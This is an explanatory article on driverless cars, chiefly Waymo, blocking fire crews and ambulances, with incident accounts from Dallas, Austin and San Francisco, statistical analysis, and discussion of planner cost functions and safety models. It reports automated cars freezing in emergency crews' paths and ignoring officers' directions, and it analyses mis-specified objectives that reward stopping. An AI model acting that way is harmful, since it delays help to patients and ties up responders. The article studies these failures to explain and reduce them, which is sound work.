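On 28 May 2026, an apartment in the Oak Cliff area of Dallas exploded as firefighters were about to enter it after someone reported a gas leak there. Three people died, including a baby, and more than 100 firefighters fought the blaze at its height. An empty Waymo stood sideways in a nearby street. KERA News' *Oak Cliff apartment explosion first responder was blocked by a Waymo* (2026) describes the body camera video of Jonathan Banda, a deputy constable who tried to move the car.

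Banda tells the car several times to go forward. He reaches inside and grabs the steering wheel, but the car stays where it is. When a remote assistant comes on the speaker, Banda explains that there is a fire around the corner and that the car has to move as soon as possible. The assistant asks for a second, and more than 30 seconds later says the system seems to be having an issue. Banda offers to move the car himself, but the assistant says he must first give his agency and badge number. "Come on, man, we need you to move it," Banda says, then gets in and drives the car out of the street. The exchange takes about three and a half minutes.

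Waymo has a reason to ask who is taking over its car, since a thief could claim to be a police officer. But the assistant spent more than half a minute trying to solve the problem remotely before asking, while the deputy could hear sirens approaching.

Waymo disputed that its car had blocked anyone. It said the car was leaving the area, as other cars were, and had paused partway through a three-point turn to let traffic pass when the officer walked up. It also said the street stayed clear and other vehicles went by unimpeded while he dealt with the car. FOX 35 Orlando's *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* describes the street as partially blocked, which is compatible with that. But a gap wide enough for a car may be too narrow for a fire engine, and Banda said another engine was coming down the street with hoses as the assistant released the car to him. He seems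 to have cleared the way just in time, since neither report says the engine had to stop.

The car did not follow an officer's direction or meet the unwritten duty to get out of the way before a crew has to ask. The Austin car on Nueces Street had also stopped partway through a turn that would have taken it away from the emergency. A turning car takes up much more of a street's width than one travelling along it, so stopping mid-turn can close the road, even if the same pause would be courteous elsewhere.

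TechCrunch found at least six incidents up to March 2026 in which first responders had to take physical control of a Waymo during an emergency, according to TNW's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*.

### The Fourth of July

In another mass stoppage, more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's Independence Day fireworks and blocked it for hours, KQED reported. Tow trucks had to take several away because their batteries had died in the heavy traffic, according to KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed*. Bystanders said that Waymos with charge left also made mistakes that backed up traffic for blocks. One man, stuck for two hours, said people got out to yell at the Waymos because there was no driver to yell at.

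Waymo told Gazetteer SF that unplanned road closures had contributed to the congestion, and that its roadside team had worked with the city's emergency centre to clear the cars. The closures are a fair excuse for getting stuck in traffic but a weaker one for running out of charge there, since most drivers with a low battery would have tried to leave or find a charger.

A Waymo also caught fire with a passenger inside after driving over small fireworks that a man was setting off in the street, according to BGR's *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*. The passenger got out unhurt. An empty Waymo caught fire in a similar way.

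None of these accounts mentions a delayed ambulance or fire engine, but a crew called to the fireworks would have needed the same roads. The jam also had a different cause from the one in December. Faster answers from remote assistants would have freed many of the cars stopped at dark traffic lights in December, but they could not have moved a car with a dead battery.

### Sorting the failures

All of these cars belonged to Waymo. It has the largest fleet, so its cars have the most chances to get in the way, and their involvement does not show that Tesla, Amazon's Zoox or China's Baidu do better. Axios reported from federal data that Tesla's robotaxis had at least 14 crashes in Austin in less than a year, but a crash count does not measure how a car behaves in front of an ambulance. Cruise's cars did many of the same things in 2022 and 2023 with different software, which suggests that the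 problem is not limited to Waymo. Austin has addressed its requests for closures and disaster planning to every operator in the city.

The table sorts the cases by type. Some appear twice, because a car can block a street and ignore an officer at the same time. A few cases are from 2023, included because they illustrate a type better than more recent ones. The table also includes an allegation by SEIU California, a union backing the state bill on robotaxis, that cars have driven through police standoffs.

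| Type | Cases | Duty that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to give way | Complaints in Austin and other cities that Waymos do not yield properly, which Axios reported; the Waymo that turned across a fire engine's path in San Francisco in March 2023 | Yield to a siren |
| Entering a scene | The Austin fire hose in October 2025; the police standoffs that the union cites | Keep away from working crews and off their hoses |
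| Freezing in a path | The three blocked responses during the power cut; Nueces Street; Dallas; the fire station on Powell Street in 2023 | Let crews through, and leave before they have to ask |
| Ignoring directions | Sixth and Guadalupe streets in Austin; Dallas | Obey an officer or firefighter |
| Fleet-wide stoppage | The power cut of 20 December 2025; the fireworks of 4 July 2026 | Keep the streets usable in a crisis, which traffic law mostly addresses one driver at a time |

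In November 2026, a Waymo on a freeway near San Francisco tried to get around patrol cars that were holding back traffic, another case of a robotaxi failing to follow directions.

In most of the well-documented cases since late 2025, the car was stopped and a crew needed it to move. This may be partly because such cases are easier to film. A car that fails to pull over for a siren is gone in seconds, while one that blocks a street stays long enough for a bystander's phone or an officer's body camera to record it. But the pattern also appears in San Francisco's dispatch records, which do not depend on video.

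## How often do robotaxis get in the way, and what harm does it do?

Austin has kept a public list of incidents involving driverless cars since 2023. In July 2026 the Austin American-Statesman used the list to report that the cars had blocked traffic or ignored police directions in 25% of the incidents that people reported to the city between July 2023 and June 2026. (Off the Kuff's *More robotaxi safety issues*, a blog post, quotes the article at length.) Because this is a share of complaints, it can't be used on its own to work out how often robotaxis get in the way.

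### Austin's incident database

City staff compile the list of robotaxi incidents from other departments' reports and requests to 311, the non-emergency line, according to the City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles* page. They update it on Mondays and leave out incidents reported only on social media. The city warns that the reports are "not validated". The police and fire departments filed 31 of the first 73 reports, according to Axios' *Austin residents and first responders report issues with robotaxis* (2024). Residents complained about minor collisions, near misses with pedestrians, and cars that idled on their streets all night.

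Austin's list of robotaxi complaints has grown unevenly. Axios' *Austin emergency officials grapple with autonomous vehicles* (2023) counted 40 between July and early October 2023. Cruise stopped its driverless service that October, and the list took another 14 months to reach 73, of which 53 concerned Cruise and 19 Waymo. It grew faster as Waymo expanded, reaching 230 by 9 March 2026 in The Texas Tribune's count and 248 by late April in The Austin Chronicle's.

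The categories are collisions, near misses, stalled cars, blocked traffic, ignored police directions and other safety hazards. Near misses made up almost 30% of the first 73 reports. Blocked traffic is a broad category, and much of it has nothing to do with emergencies. On the day of a big university football game in October 2024, one Waymo partly blocked an intersection and held up a bus under escort, while another ignored police and drove past security. Both incidents count toward the Statesman's 25%. A car that failed to pull over for a siren might count as a near miss instead, which the 25% excludes. Nobody can tell from the percentage how many of the 60 or so reports involved an ambulance or a fire engine.

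Police officers see a different mix of problems. The Police Executive Research Forum (PERF, 2025) interviewed police officials in Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. Lieutenant William White of the Austin police told PERF that the "vast majority" of his department's problems with Waymo were inconsistent responses to traffic control (especially to mounted officers), opportunistic driving, and blocked traffic. That is far more than a quarter, probably because police encounter robotaxis mostly while directing traffic, whereas residents who call 311 have usually seen something else.

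The list also misses many incidents. For 2024, the city recorded two collisions involving a self-driving car. The Tribune counted fewer than two dozen in federal records for Austin that year, most of which had evidently never been reported to the city. Some were probably too minor for anyone to report locally. But companies have to report collisions to the federal government, and if a city can miss most of those, it can easily miss an ambulance that lost 20 seconds behind a stopped car.

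The database can still serve its intended purpose. In *Autonomous Vehicle Update*, a presentation to Austin's transportation commission, Bray (2025) explained that staff use the reports to give companies feedback, find places where trouble recurs and inform state and federal agencies. An incomplete list is good enough for finding a bad intersection, but much less suited to measuring whether the cars are getting better or worse.

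### Counts, shares and rates

The rate at which robotaxis get in the way is the number of incidents divided by some measure of exposure, such as miles driven or the number of cars. The best measure would be encounters, the number of times a robotaxi came near a working emergency crew, because only then could it block one. Operators could probably count encounters from their cars' recordings, but they have not published a count.

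The choice matters because a count, a share and a rate can all move in different directions. The figures in this table are invented.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 1 million | 5 million |
| Reports of a blocked crew | 20 | 50 |
| Reports of every kind | 80 | 100 |
| Blocked crews as a share of all reports | 25% | 50% |
| Blocked crews per million miles | 20 | 10 |

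In the second year, robotaxis block more than twice as many fire crews as in the first, and these incidents make up twice the share of all complaints, even though the cars block crews half as often per mile. A fire chief who says the problem is growing and a company that says its cars are improving would both be right.

Comparing robotaxi companies by total crashes can mislead when their fleets differ in size. In Austin, Waymo reported 60 crashes between June 2025 and February 2026, and Tesla reported 15, according to Government Technology. But Waymo had 200 cars there, while Tesla had fewer than 40, many still with a human safety monitor on board. Waymo had slightly fewer crashes per car.

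This distinction matters for the complaint that San Francisco and Austin officials made to federal regulators in March 2026, which WIRED covered in *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse*. Austin's database allows a rough check. The Dallas Observer counted 31 incidents in Austin in 2026 by about mid-May, or seven a month. Subtracting these from the total leaves at least 217 at the end of 2025, so the list must have grown by 11 or 12 a month that year. Meanwhile, Waymo's Austin fleet grew from a little over 100 cars in August 2025 to 200. Its driverless mileage in the city rose from 3.2 million miles by June 2025, according to EVMagz, to 21.1 million a year later. Reports per car seem to have fallen by more than half.

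This is weak evidence. The reports cover every company, and the totals come from different news outlets on different dates. People also report more when robotaxis are in the news. The list grew by 18 in the seven weeks after 9 March, roughly twice the pace of the weeks before, but publicity after the mass shooting may explain that just as well as a change in the cars would. Still, if Waymo's driving in Austin had become generally worse while its fleet doubled, the monthly number of reports would probably have risen sharply, and it fell.

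The officials may still be right that robotaxis have become worse in some respects. Carroll, of San Francisco, spoke of backsliding only in "some things". A software update could easily make a car worse at leaving a fire scene while improving everything else it does, and an overall count would not show the decline. The police officials who spoke to PERF a few months earlier gave a calmer account, describing "some common traffic issues", though police complaints differ somewhat from those of fire and ambulance crews.

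Crews also have good reason to care about the total number of blockages. An ambulance service answers about the same number of calls however many robotaxis are on the road. If the fleet grows tenfold and each car blocks ambulances half as often per mile, the service will meet about five times as many blockages. The rate per mile is the right way to judge the software, but the burden on the city depends on the number of blockages per emergency call.

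*NHTSA Gave Robotaxi Companies 23 Days to Fix Emergency Interference*, published on Live in the Future, a website of AI-written articles, estimates a national rate of about one incident per 9 million miles. It bases this on ten publicised incidents from the first half of 2026 and an estimated 104 million miles of driving. The list appears to include the Dallas gas explosion twice, but a much bigger problem is that most incidents never make the news. At the estimated rate, Waymo's cars would have caused two or three incidents in all their driving in Austin. Even if only a tenth of Austin's 60 or so reports of blocked traffic and ignored officers involved emergency crews, the true rate would be higher. The article suggests the real figure could be two to five times its estimate, and judging by Austin's records, it could be higher still.

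### How often do human drivers get in the way?

Human drivers block ambulances too. A fair assessment of robotaxis would compare how often each does so, but nobody seems to have published a rate for human drivers. Live in the Future looked for comparable data and found none.

Surveys, police fines and research on "move over" laws are poor substitutes for a count of how often human drivers block emergency vehicles. In a survey, drivers can admit to blocking an ambulance only if they noticed it, and the worst offenders may never have heard the siren. Fines cover only the cases in which an officer had time to stop the driver, and an officer on the way to a shooting does not have time. "Move over" laws cover a different duty, which is to change lanes or slow down when passing an emergency vehicle parked at the roadside. That duty matters most on fast roads, while most of the robotaxi incidents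 happened on city streets.

Robotaxi incidents are also much easier to report than incidents involving human-driven vehicles. If a Waymo doesn't follow an Austin officer's directions, the officer can identify the company from the name on the car and report the incident to a city department that keeps a list. That list doesn't include pickup trucks and delivery vans whose drivers ignore an officer.

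The harm also depends on how long each blockage lasts. The City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023), a set of slides for state regulators, called eye contact, simple gestures and conversation "much faster than AV substitutes". The city recorded robotaxi incidents lasting from minutes to hours. Human drivers might therefore block ambulances more often per mile than robotaxis do and still delay them less.

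Researchers could settle much of this with footage from cameras that many emergency vehicles may already carry. They would review a few thousand ambulance runs through a city with robotaxis, count the robotaxis and human-driven cars that the ambulances came up behind, and time how long each took to clear the way. This would show how often each kind of car fails to yield on the same streets, and how long each failure delays the ambulance.

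### The crash record

Researchers know far more about robotaxi crashes than about how often robotaxis get in the way. Waymo publishes a comparison covering 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers on similar streets. That is 82% fewer, or a difference of 841 crashes over the whole distance. Waymo's cars also had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, a difference of 55.

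These are the company's own calculations, but independent researchers have reached a similar result. In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' highly automated cars between 2021 and 2024. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known brand, because companies report minor scrapes that human drivers often don't. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met this standard in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but this figure is based on two crashes.

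Teoh and colleagues also point out that about half of the Waymos in these crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to be hurt and the injury figures look somewhat better than they otherwise would. They could not assess any other company because only Waymo publishes its mileage, so Waymo's record is not evidence about Tesla or Zoox.

These comparisons don't count blocked ambulances. Companies draw on crash reports that they must file with the federal government, which rarely include cases of blocking or delaying emergency vehicles, as The Verge noted in an article carried by The Verge Today (2026). Waymo's comparison is narrower still, since it includes a crash only if something touched the Waymo. This rule is sound because police records of human crashes also leave out cars that weren't hit. But it would exclude an accident like the one on Lincoln Way in San Francisco in 2023, when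 an oncoming Cruise car drew away the person guiding a reversing fire engine. The engine then hit a parked car, but nothing touched the Cruise.

The blockage counts likewise don't measure crashes. A car that stopped whenever it was unsure might have few crashes in Waymo's table but many incidents in Austin's database. Even with 82% fewer injury crashes, robotaxis can still keep a fire engine from leaving its station. But a list of blocked engines doesn't show that robotaxis are more dangerous than the cars they replace. Weighing blockages against the reduction in crashes requires knowing how much harm a blockage does.

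### What a delay costs a patient

The harm depends heavily on who is waiting for the ambulance. *Timing is survival*, a study of emergency calls in Norway, cites research that each minute without treatment lowers a cardiac arrest patient's chance of survival by 5% to 12%. If a patient starts with a 20% chance and each minute removes 5% to 12% of the remaining chance, a two-minute delay would lower it to between 15% and 18%. The delay on Nueces Street in Austin was about that long.

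Most people who call an ambulance are not in cardiac arrest. A 2026 study by Norwegian researchers in *Epidemiology* estimated the effect of delays across all kinds of emergency. According to Live in the Future's summary, a five-minute delay raised the probability of death by 0.10 percentage points, or one extra death per 1,000 delayed patients, and added about €616 to a patient's hospital costs within a year.

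Estimates of this kind are difficult to make because dispatchers send help fastest to the sickest people, so a simple comparison of fast and slow responses can make delay look harmless or even beneficial. Norway also differs from the cities where robotaxis operate. Its official target is to reach 90% of urban patients within 12 minutes and 90% of rural ones within 25, according to *Using machine learning to assess the extent of busy ambulances*. American ambulances take seven or eight minutes on average. Five extra minutes might matter either more or less when added to a shorter wait.

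The average is compatible with the cardiac arrest figures because the danger is concentrated in a small number of patients. Nearly all blocked ambulances will do no lasting harm, but a few could lead to a death. The Austin ambulance service said, according to the Statesman, that the blockage on the night of the mass shooting did not affect patient outcomes. That is believable, but it is weak evidence that the next blockage will be harmless, because almost any single blockage would probably do no harm even if blockages in general were dangerous. Harm is more plausible in San Francisco, where an ambulance arrived 40 minutes late during the power cut, but the city has not said what happened to the patient.

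The Norwegian figure at least allows a comparison of orders of magnitude. At that average, robotaxis would have to delay 10,000 patients by five minutes each to cause ten deaths. No count of incidents comes close to that, even with a generous allowance for unreported ones. Waymo's cars appear to have avoided hundreds of injury crashes. On present evidence, they have very probably spared people much more injury than they have caused by getting in the way.

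That conclusion applies only to patients. A late fire engine can do more harm than a late ambulance if the fire spreads to the next building, and there is no equivalent estimate for fire engines. The comparison also doesn't excuse the blockages. A competent human driver is expected both to avoid crashes and to move when a firefighter waves, so nobody has to choose between a robotaxi that does one and a robotaxi that does the other.

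### The cost to crews

Some of the harm falls on the crews. According to WIRED, one fire official at the March meeting with regulators called the cars "a safety issue for our crews as well as the victims". Talking to a robotaxi's loudspeaker takes a firefighter away from the fire, and a car on a hose can cut off the water to someone inside a burning building. These harms can occur even when every patient does well, and they would not appear in hospital records.

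Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley have begun surveying police, fire, ambulance and traffic staff about their experiences with robotaxis, and especially want responses from cities where Waymo and Zoox operate. EMS1's *Survey asks EMS, fire and police* (2026), published on 24 November, reports that the results could help shape the design of the cars and the rules for them. The survey is anonymous and takes five to eight minutes, according to Cedar News' *What's it like to respond around autonomous vehicles?* (2026).

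They have also invited people who have never met a robotaxi on a call to take the survey. This is sensible, because surveying only people with an incident to report would make trouble look universal. Even so, people with a grievance are more likely to spend eight minutes on a questionnaire, and few will remember the robotaxis that pulled over properly. The survey may show which failures crews find most dangerous and how much of their time the cars take up, but it is unlikely to produce a reliable failure rate. That would still require the operators' records of every emergency vehicle their cars have met.

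## Why does a car that avoids collisions still block an ambulance?

A stopped car rarely hits anything, so a driving system built to avoid collisions tends to stop in uncertain situations. Most of the recent blockages involved a stopped car.

The planner is the part of the system that decides where the car goes next. In a common design, it generates several possible movements, calculates a penalty for each and carries out the one with the lowest penalty. The penalty adds up the things the engineers want to avoid, each weighted by how bad they consider it. The research planner in *Towards Cooperative Motion Planning for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2017) follows the lowest-penalty plan that has a workable "plan B", and brakes hard if no plan has one.

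Robotaxi companies do not publish the weights their planners give to different goals, and newer systems learn much of their driving from examples. But *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) lists three things the company evaluated at the time: collisions, compliance with road rules, and whether passengers arrive without delay. A planner that weighed only those three things would be far simpler than a real one, but it shows how a car can avoid collisions and still block an ambulance.

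### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a robotaxi meets an oncoming ambulance on a street too narrow for both. The car can stop and ask a remote assistant for advice, reverse to a gap between parked cars, or mount the kerb. It loses 10,000 points for a collision and a tenth of a point for each second of the passenger's time.

| | Stop and wait | Reverse to a gap | Mount the kerb |
|---|---|---|---|
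| Chance of a collision | 0.01% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Expected collision cost | 1 | 20 | 100 |
| Cost of breaking rules | 0 | 4 | 25 |
| Cost of the passenger's delay | 6 (60 seconds) | 3 (30 seconds) | 2 (20 seconds) |
| **Total** | **7** | **27** | **127** |
| Ambulance's delay, which costs nothing | 60 seconds | 20 seconds | 10 seconds |

Stopping scores best by a wide margin, although it is the worst choice for the ambulance. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) points out that a cost function gives no weight to anything it leaves out. In this example, only the passenger's delay counts against stopping, and that disappears when the car is empty, as the Waymo near the Dallas explosion was. Smoke, crowds and flashing lights favor stopping even more, because they make every movement look riskier but hardly change the risk of standing still.

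Now add a cost for each second that the car delays the ambulance.

| Cost per second of ambulance delay | Stop | Reverse | Mount the kerb | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 27 | 127 | Stop |
| 0.25 | 22 | 32 | 129.5 | Stop |
| 1 | 67 | 47 | 137 | Reverse |
| 20 | 1,207 | 427 | 327 | Mount the kerb |

Reversing scores 20 points worse than stopping but saves the ambulance 40 seconds, so it is the better choice once each second saved is worth more than half a point. Mounting the kerb scores another 100 points worse and saves only ten more seconds, so it is the best choice only when each second is worth more than ten points.

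At 20 points a second, 500 seconds of ambulance delay count as much as a collision, and the planner would accept a 1% chance of hitting someone on the pavement to save the ambulance ten seconds. If harm grows in proportion to delay, the Norwegian average of one extra death per 1,000 patients delayed by five minutes implies about one death per 600 patients delayed by 500 seconds. Hitting a pedestrian is probably much more likely to kill someone, so 20 points a second is far too high. One point a second is easier to defend, but that value can't be derived from the mathematics alone.

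Engineers can check a weight by working out the trade-off it implies. Knox and colleagues did this for published research on cars that learn to drive by trial and error. They compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well and then crashes halfway. Of the nine reward functions they could assess, seven scored the car that crashed higher. None of the nine required safer driving than the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. These research systems erred towards moving, whereas robotaxis err towards stopping, but they show how easily experts can choose bad weights. All eight teams that explained their method had adjusted the function until the car drove acceptably. A weight chosen that way might work on the streets where the team tested it but fail badly elsewhere.

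A planner can account for the delay its car causes others. The one in *An Integrated Framework of Decision Making and Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) already weighs another vehicle's safety, comfort and travel efficiency. It is harder to choose how much weight to give an ambulance's delay and to predict how long the ambulance will wait.

### How a stationary car satisfies the safety models

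Some engineers prefer firm limits to weights. The best-known set is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, described in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at the driver-assistance company Mobileye to prove mathematically that a car would never cause a crash. It has five rules: do not hit someone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not take the right of way, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

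The model turns the first rule into a minimum distance between a car and the one ahead:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

Here v is the rear car's speed and u is the front car's speed. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to a, and then brakes at b or harder. The front car may brake at up to B. If the formula gives a negative number, the minimum distance is zero. A rear car closer than the minimum distance must brake after its response time, or stay stopped if it has already stopped.

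Suppose both cars are stationary, the response time is one second, and a is 2 and b is 4 metres per second squared. The minimum distance is then 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 metres. On a single-lane road, a robotaxi that has stopped one metre behind another car is not allowed to creep forward, even to make room for an ambulance behind it.

Under the model, the front car also has no duty to make way for a vehicle behind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that if it had to speed up when another car approached fast from the rear, it might have to brake for the car ahead at the same moment. Resolving such conflicts would mean considering all the vehicles together, which takes much more computation and a different kind of proof. An ambulance coming up behind a robotaxi in traffic creates this problem.

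The model's designers warned that overly defensive cars would confuse human drivers and block traffic, but they treated avoiding this as a goal for whoever designs the rules and chooses the numbers. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets the model as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving combined with a permission to drive assertively. Under this reading, a car can stay stopped in the road indefinitely without breaking a rule, because a permission to move doesn't require it to move.

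The minimal risk condition has a similar gap. California's definition mentions only crashes, as does the one in SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the industry's standard vocabulary for automated driving. A note in *J3016* says that reaching the condition may mean stopping in the car's current path. The British definition, in BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), refers to "a collision or other loss", which could arguably include an ambulance's lost time.

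Smith, who wrote about the San Francisco power cut, had identified a deeper problem in a 2022 post for Stanford CIS. If the minimal risk condition is the best stop a system can manage, a system that can only stop in its lane always succeeds. Smith proposed judging the stop by what the road and the rest of the car allow, regardless of the driving system's own limits. Under this test, a car with a broken driveshaft could stop in its lane without failing, but a car that lost its sensors after hitting a deer would fail if it could otherwise have reached the shoulder. This would keep more cars out of traffic lanes, though a car at the kerb can still block the space a ladder truck needs to set up.

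Regulators have also written more about stopping than about starting again. In *Automated vehicles*, a study of privately owned cars, Kröger and Brettin (2026) found no detailed requirements for leaving a minimal risk condition in European, German, Swiss or American rules. The EU allows a fully automated car to leave only after the system or a human operator confirms that the cause of the stop is gone. If the cause is a fire scene, the car might have to stay until the crew has finished. American robotaxis do not operate under this rule, and some of their stops, such as a pause during a three-point turn, may be ordinary driving rather than a minimal risk condition.

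Crash-based scorecards also overlook cars that block an ambulance without hitting anything. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) compares Waymo's system with a model of an attentive human driver in situations that could end in a crash. Waymo uses other tests too, but a car that is already stopped is unlikely to fail this one.

### Contracts, boxes and vases

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a machine's objective to an employment contract. Nobody can write a contract that covers every event. Suppose a firm pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and a vase stands in her path. Her contract does not mention vases, but she walks around this one because she knows that if she broke it, she could lose money or her reputation and would feel bad. Lawyers call such unstated obligations implied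 terms. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes ignores the vase.

People learn duties that their instructions leave out from law, custom and other people's disapproval, much as drivers learn to make way for an ambulance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that machines will need to predict what a community would condemn. A fixed list of norms would not be enough, because the right action depends on the circumstances. For example, a robot carrying boxes should normally avoid breaking a vase in its path, but people would probably accept the damage if the boxes held equipment that trauma patients urgently needed.

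According to research on workers with several tasks, strong rewards for the only task an employer can measure draw effort away from the others. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving. Driving has this problem too. Engineers can reward a car for finishing a trip quickly without speeding or crashing, but accommodating other drivers is "difficult to reward". A company that pushes hard to lower its crash rate could make its cars worse at giving way if nobody measures that.

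The contract comparison works best for unwritten duties, such as leaving before a crew has to ask. It explains less about a car that ignores an officer, because the law spells out the duty to obey. After San Francisco's complaints in 2022 and 2023, no operator could plausibly claim to have overlooked fire engines. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that an objective may also remain incomplete because the missing part is expensive to engineer or because nobody knows how to make a machine learn it. By 2026, these reasons were more likely than oversight.

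### Is blocking an ambulance a safety failure?

In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a law professor, argue that the word "safety" has become too narrow. ISO 26262, an international standard for vehicle electronics, defines harm as physical injury and ties hazards to malfunctions. But a robotaxi that stops in front of an ambulance may injure nobody directly and may be working as designed. They call this case a "poster child" for the harm a car can do even when its behavior is meant to be safe.

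One proposal would define acceptable safety as meeting a set of constraints. One constraint would be a low enough risk of injury, and others would cover the law, fairness and harm to the public. For example, a car might have to leave the traffic lanes whenever a fire truck with its siren on is nearby, regardless of the collision risk its software estimates.

In the invented example, engineers could rule out any action with more than a 0.5% chance of a collision or more than 30 seconds of ambulance delay. Only reversing would remain, and nobody would have to weigh a second of delay against a crash. Someone would still have to choose the two limits and decide which one to relax when no action meets both.

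Koopman and Widen also do not want good averages used to excuse bad patterns. They imagine a technology that halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths, which many people would reject. The same reasoning applies to a fleet that prevents hundreds of injuries but regularly gets in the way of fire crews.

There is a good case against widening the definition of safety. Injury crashes per million miles is a clear measure that outsiders can check and compare with human drivers. Koopman and Widen's examples of safety problems include robotaxis drawing passengers away from public transport, which is safer than driving. If that counts, two honest assessors could study the same fleet and reach opposite conclusions. A company with a poor crash record could also hide it among a dozen less precise measures.

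Publishing the crash rate unchanged, alongside a separate count of blocked emergency crews, would avoid most of this trouble. Koopman and Widen's approach allows this because a good result on one constraint cannot make up for failing another.

But the label has legal consequences. NHTSA can act against defects that pose an unreasonable risk to safety, but not against cars that are merely a nuisance. In *National AV Safety Forum*, a speech from earlier in 2026, the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, called unexplained stops in traffic lanes "odd and annoying" and distinguished them from "genuinely unsafe behaviors". In July, he wrote to developers that a car unable to interact safely with first responders was "a danger to the general public", and he called the problem a "functional insufficiency". In ISO 21448, a companion to the vehicle electronics standard, that term covers both an incomplete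 specification and a technical limitation such as poor sensing. Morrison therefore treated blocked crews as a safety matter without settling whether the objective is at fault.

### When stopping is right

Stopping is often the best response to uncertainty. A car that cannot tell whether a child is behind it should not reverse, even to let an ambulance pass. Cruise's worst accident happened because its car moved off after a collision. Making cars move more readily in confusing scenes would somewhat increase the risk of such accidents, and the people most exposed would include firefighters on foot.

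Short stops may also be tolerable if crews know how to handle them. After the Austin shooting, a spokesperson for the ambulance service told The Texas Tribune that a stalled driverless car was "something we prepare for". That is reassuring about that night, but preparing takes crews' time, and they would need to prepare less if the cars moved.

The objective may not be the cause at all. Return to the invented example and suppose the engineers have sensibly set the cost of ambulance delay at one point a second. The car should reverse, but it could still stop for any of these reasons:

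- The system thinks there is only a 40% chance that the vehicle ahead is an ambulance on a call. The expected cost of stopping falls to 31 and that of reversing to 35.
- The system cannot see clearly behind the car and puts the chance of a collision while reversing at 0.6%. Reversing now costs 87, against 67 for stopping.
- The system expects a remote assistant to free the car within ten seconds, which would bring the cost of stopping down to 12. But the assistants are busy and the answer takes a minute.

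The stopped car would look the same to a bystander in each case. A higher weight might get it moving in the first two cases, but only by making it take risks based on poor information.

### How to tell the causes apart

Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, sorted 11 incidents and recurring problems by whether perception, planning or control had failed. They judged perception at least partly responsible in five. But they worked from news reports and public records, which rarely show what a car detected. For example, they attributed the Nueces Street incident to perception and planning, although Waymo said the car had yielded when the ambulance appeared. If Waymo's account is right, the car probably detected the ambulance but responded badly.

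The cars' own records would be much better evidence.

| Possible cause | What the records would show | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The objective gives too little weight to the ambulance | The system identified the ambulance and a safe way out, but the car stayed | A different cost or a firm rule |
| Perception failed | The system missed the ambulance or the officer, or did not detect a usable gap | Better recognition |
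| Remote help was too slow | The car asked for advice and moved soon after receiving it | More assistants, or fewer questions |
| Stopping was right | There was no safe way out, even in hindsight | Keeping cars away from the scene |

Engineers could also replay an incident in a simulator, first correcting the system's picture of the scene by marking the ambulance, the officer and the free space. If the simulated car still stayed put, poor perception could not be the whole explanation. They could then supply an immediate answer from a remote assistant and see whether the car moved. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that a simulator that is accurate for one way of driving may not be for another, because people react to how the car drives. This matters less when the car only has to back up a few metres, but crews on foot might still respond in ways the simulator does not predict.

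The public evidence suggests more than one cause. Cruise said its car had detected the fire engine it blocked in April 2022, which suggests a problem with the objective or the planner. During the San Francisco power cut, slow answers from remote assistants caused much of the trouble, although Smith suggested at the time that the cars might also have been rejecting the advice they received. In Dallas, an assistant was already on the line, so a shorter queue would not have helped. The cars at Sixth and Guadalupe streets in Austin evidently had a way out, since they left once someone reached the remote assistants. They either did not recognise the crews' hand signals or could not act on them without approval.

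## How does a driverless car recognise a siren, an officer's signal or an emergency scene?

Recognising an emergency involves several separate tasks, and the technology is much better at some than at others. Researchers have built siren detectors that miss almost no sirens in an open car park, but published systems for reading hand signals are still poor, and tests rarely cover fire hoses or caution tape. Robotaxi companies publish few measurements, so most of the figures come from universities, whose systems are smaller and learn from less data than the companies' systems.

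### Hearing a siren

A siren often reaches a car before the ambulance comes into view. The software turns the sound into a spectrogram, a picture of its pitches over time, and a neural network trained on labelled recordings looks for the pattern of a siren. To find the direction, the software compares microphones, because sound reaches the nearer one first. For a distant siren and two microphones side by side, the delay between them is

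τ = d sin θ / c

Here d is the distance between the microphones, θ is the siren's angle from straight ahead and c is the speed of sound, about 343 metres per second. If the microphones are 1.7 metres apart, the sound of a siren 30° to one side reaches the nearer microphone 2.5 milliseconds before the farther one. A siren behind the car can produce the same delay, so the car needs more than two microphones.

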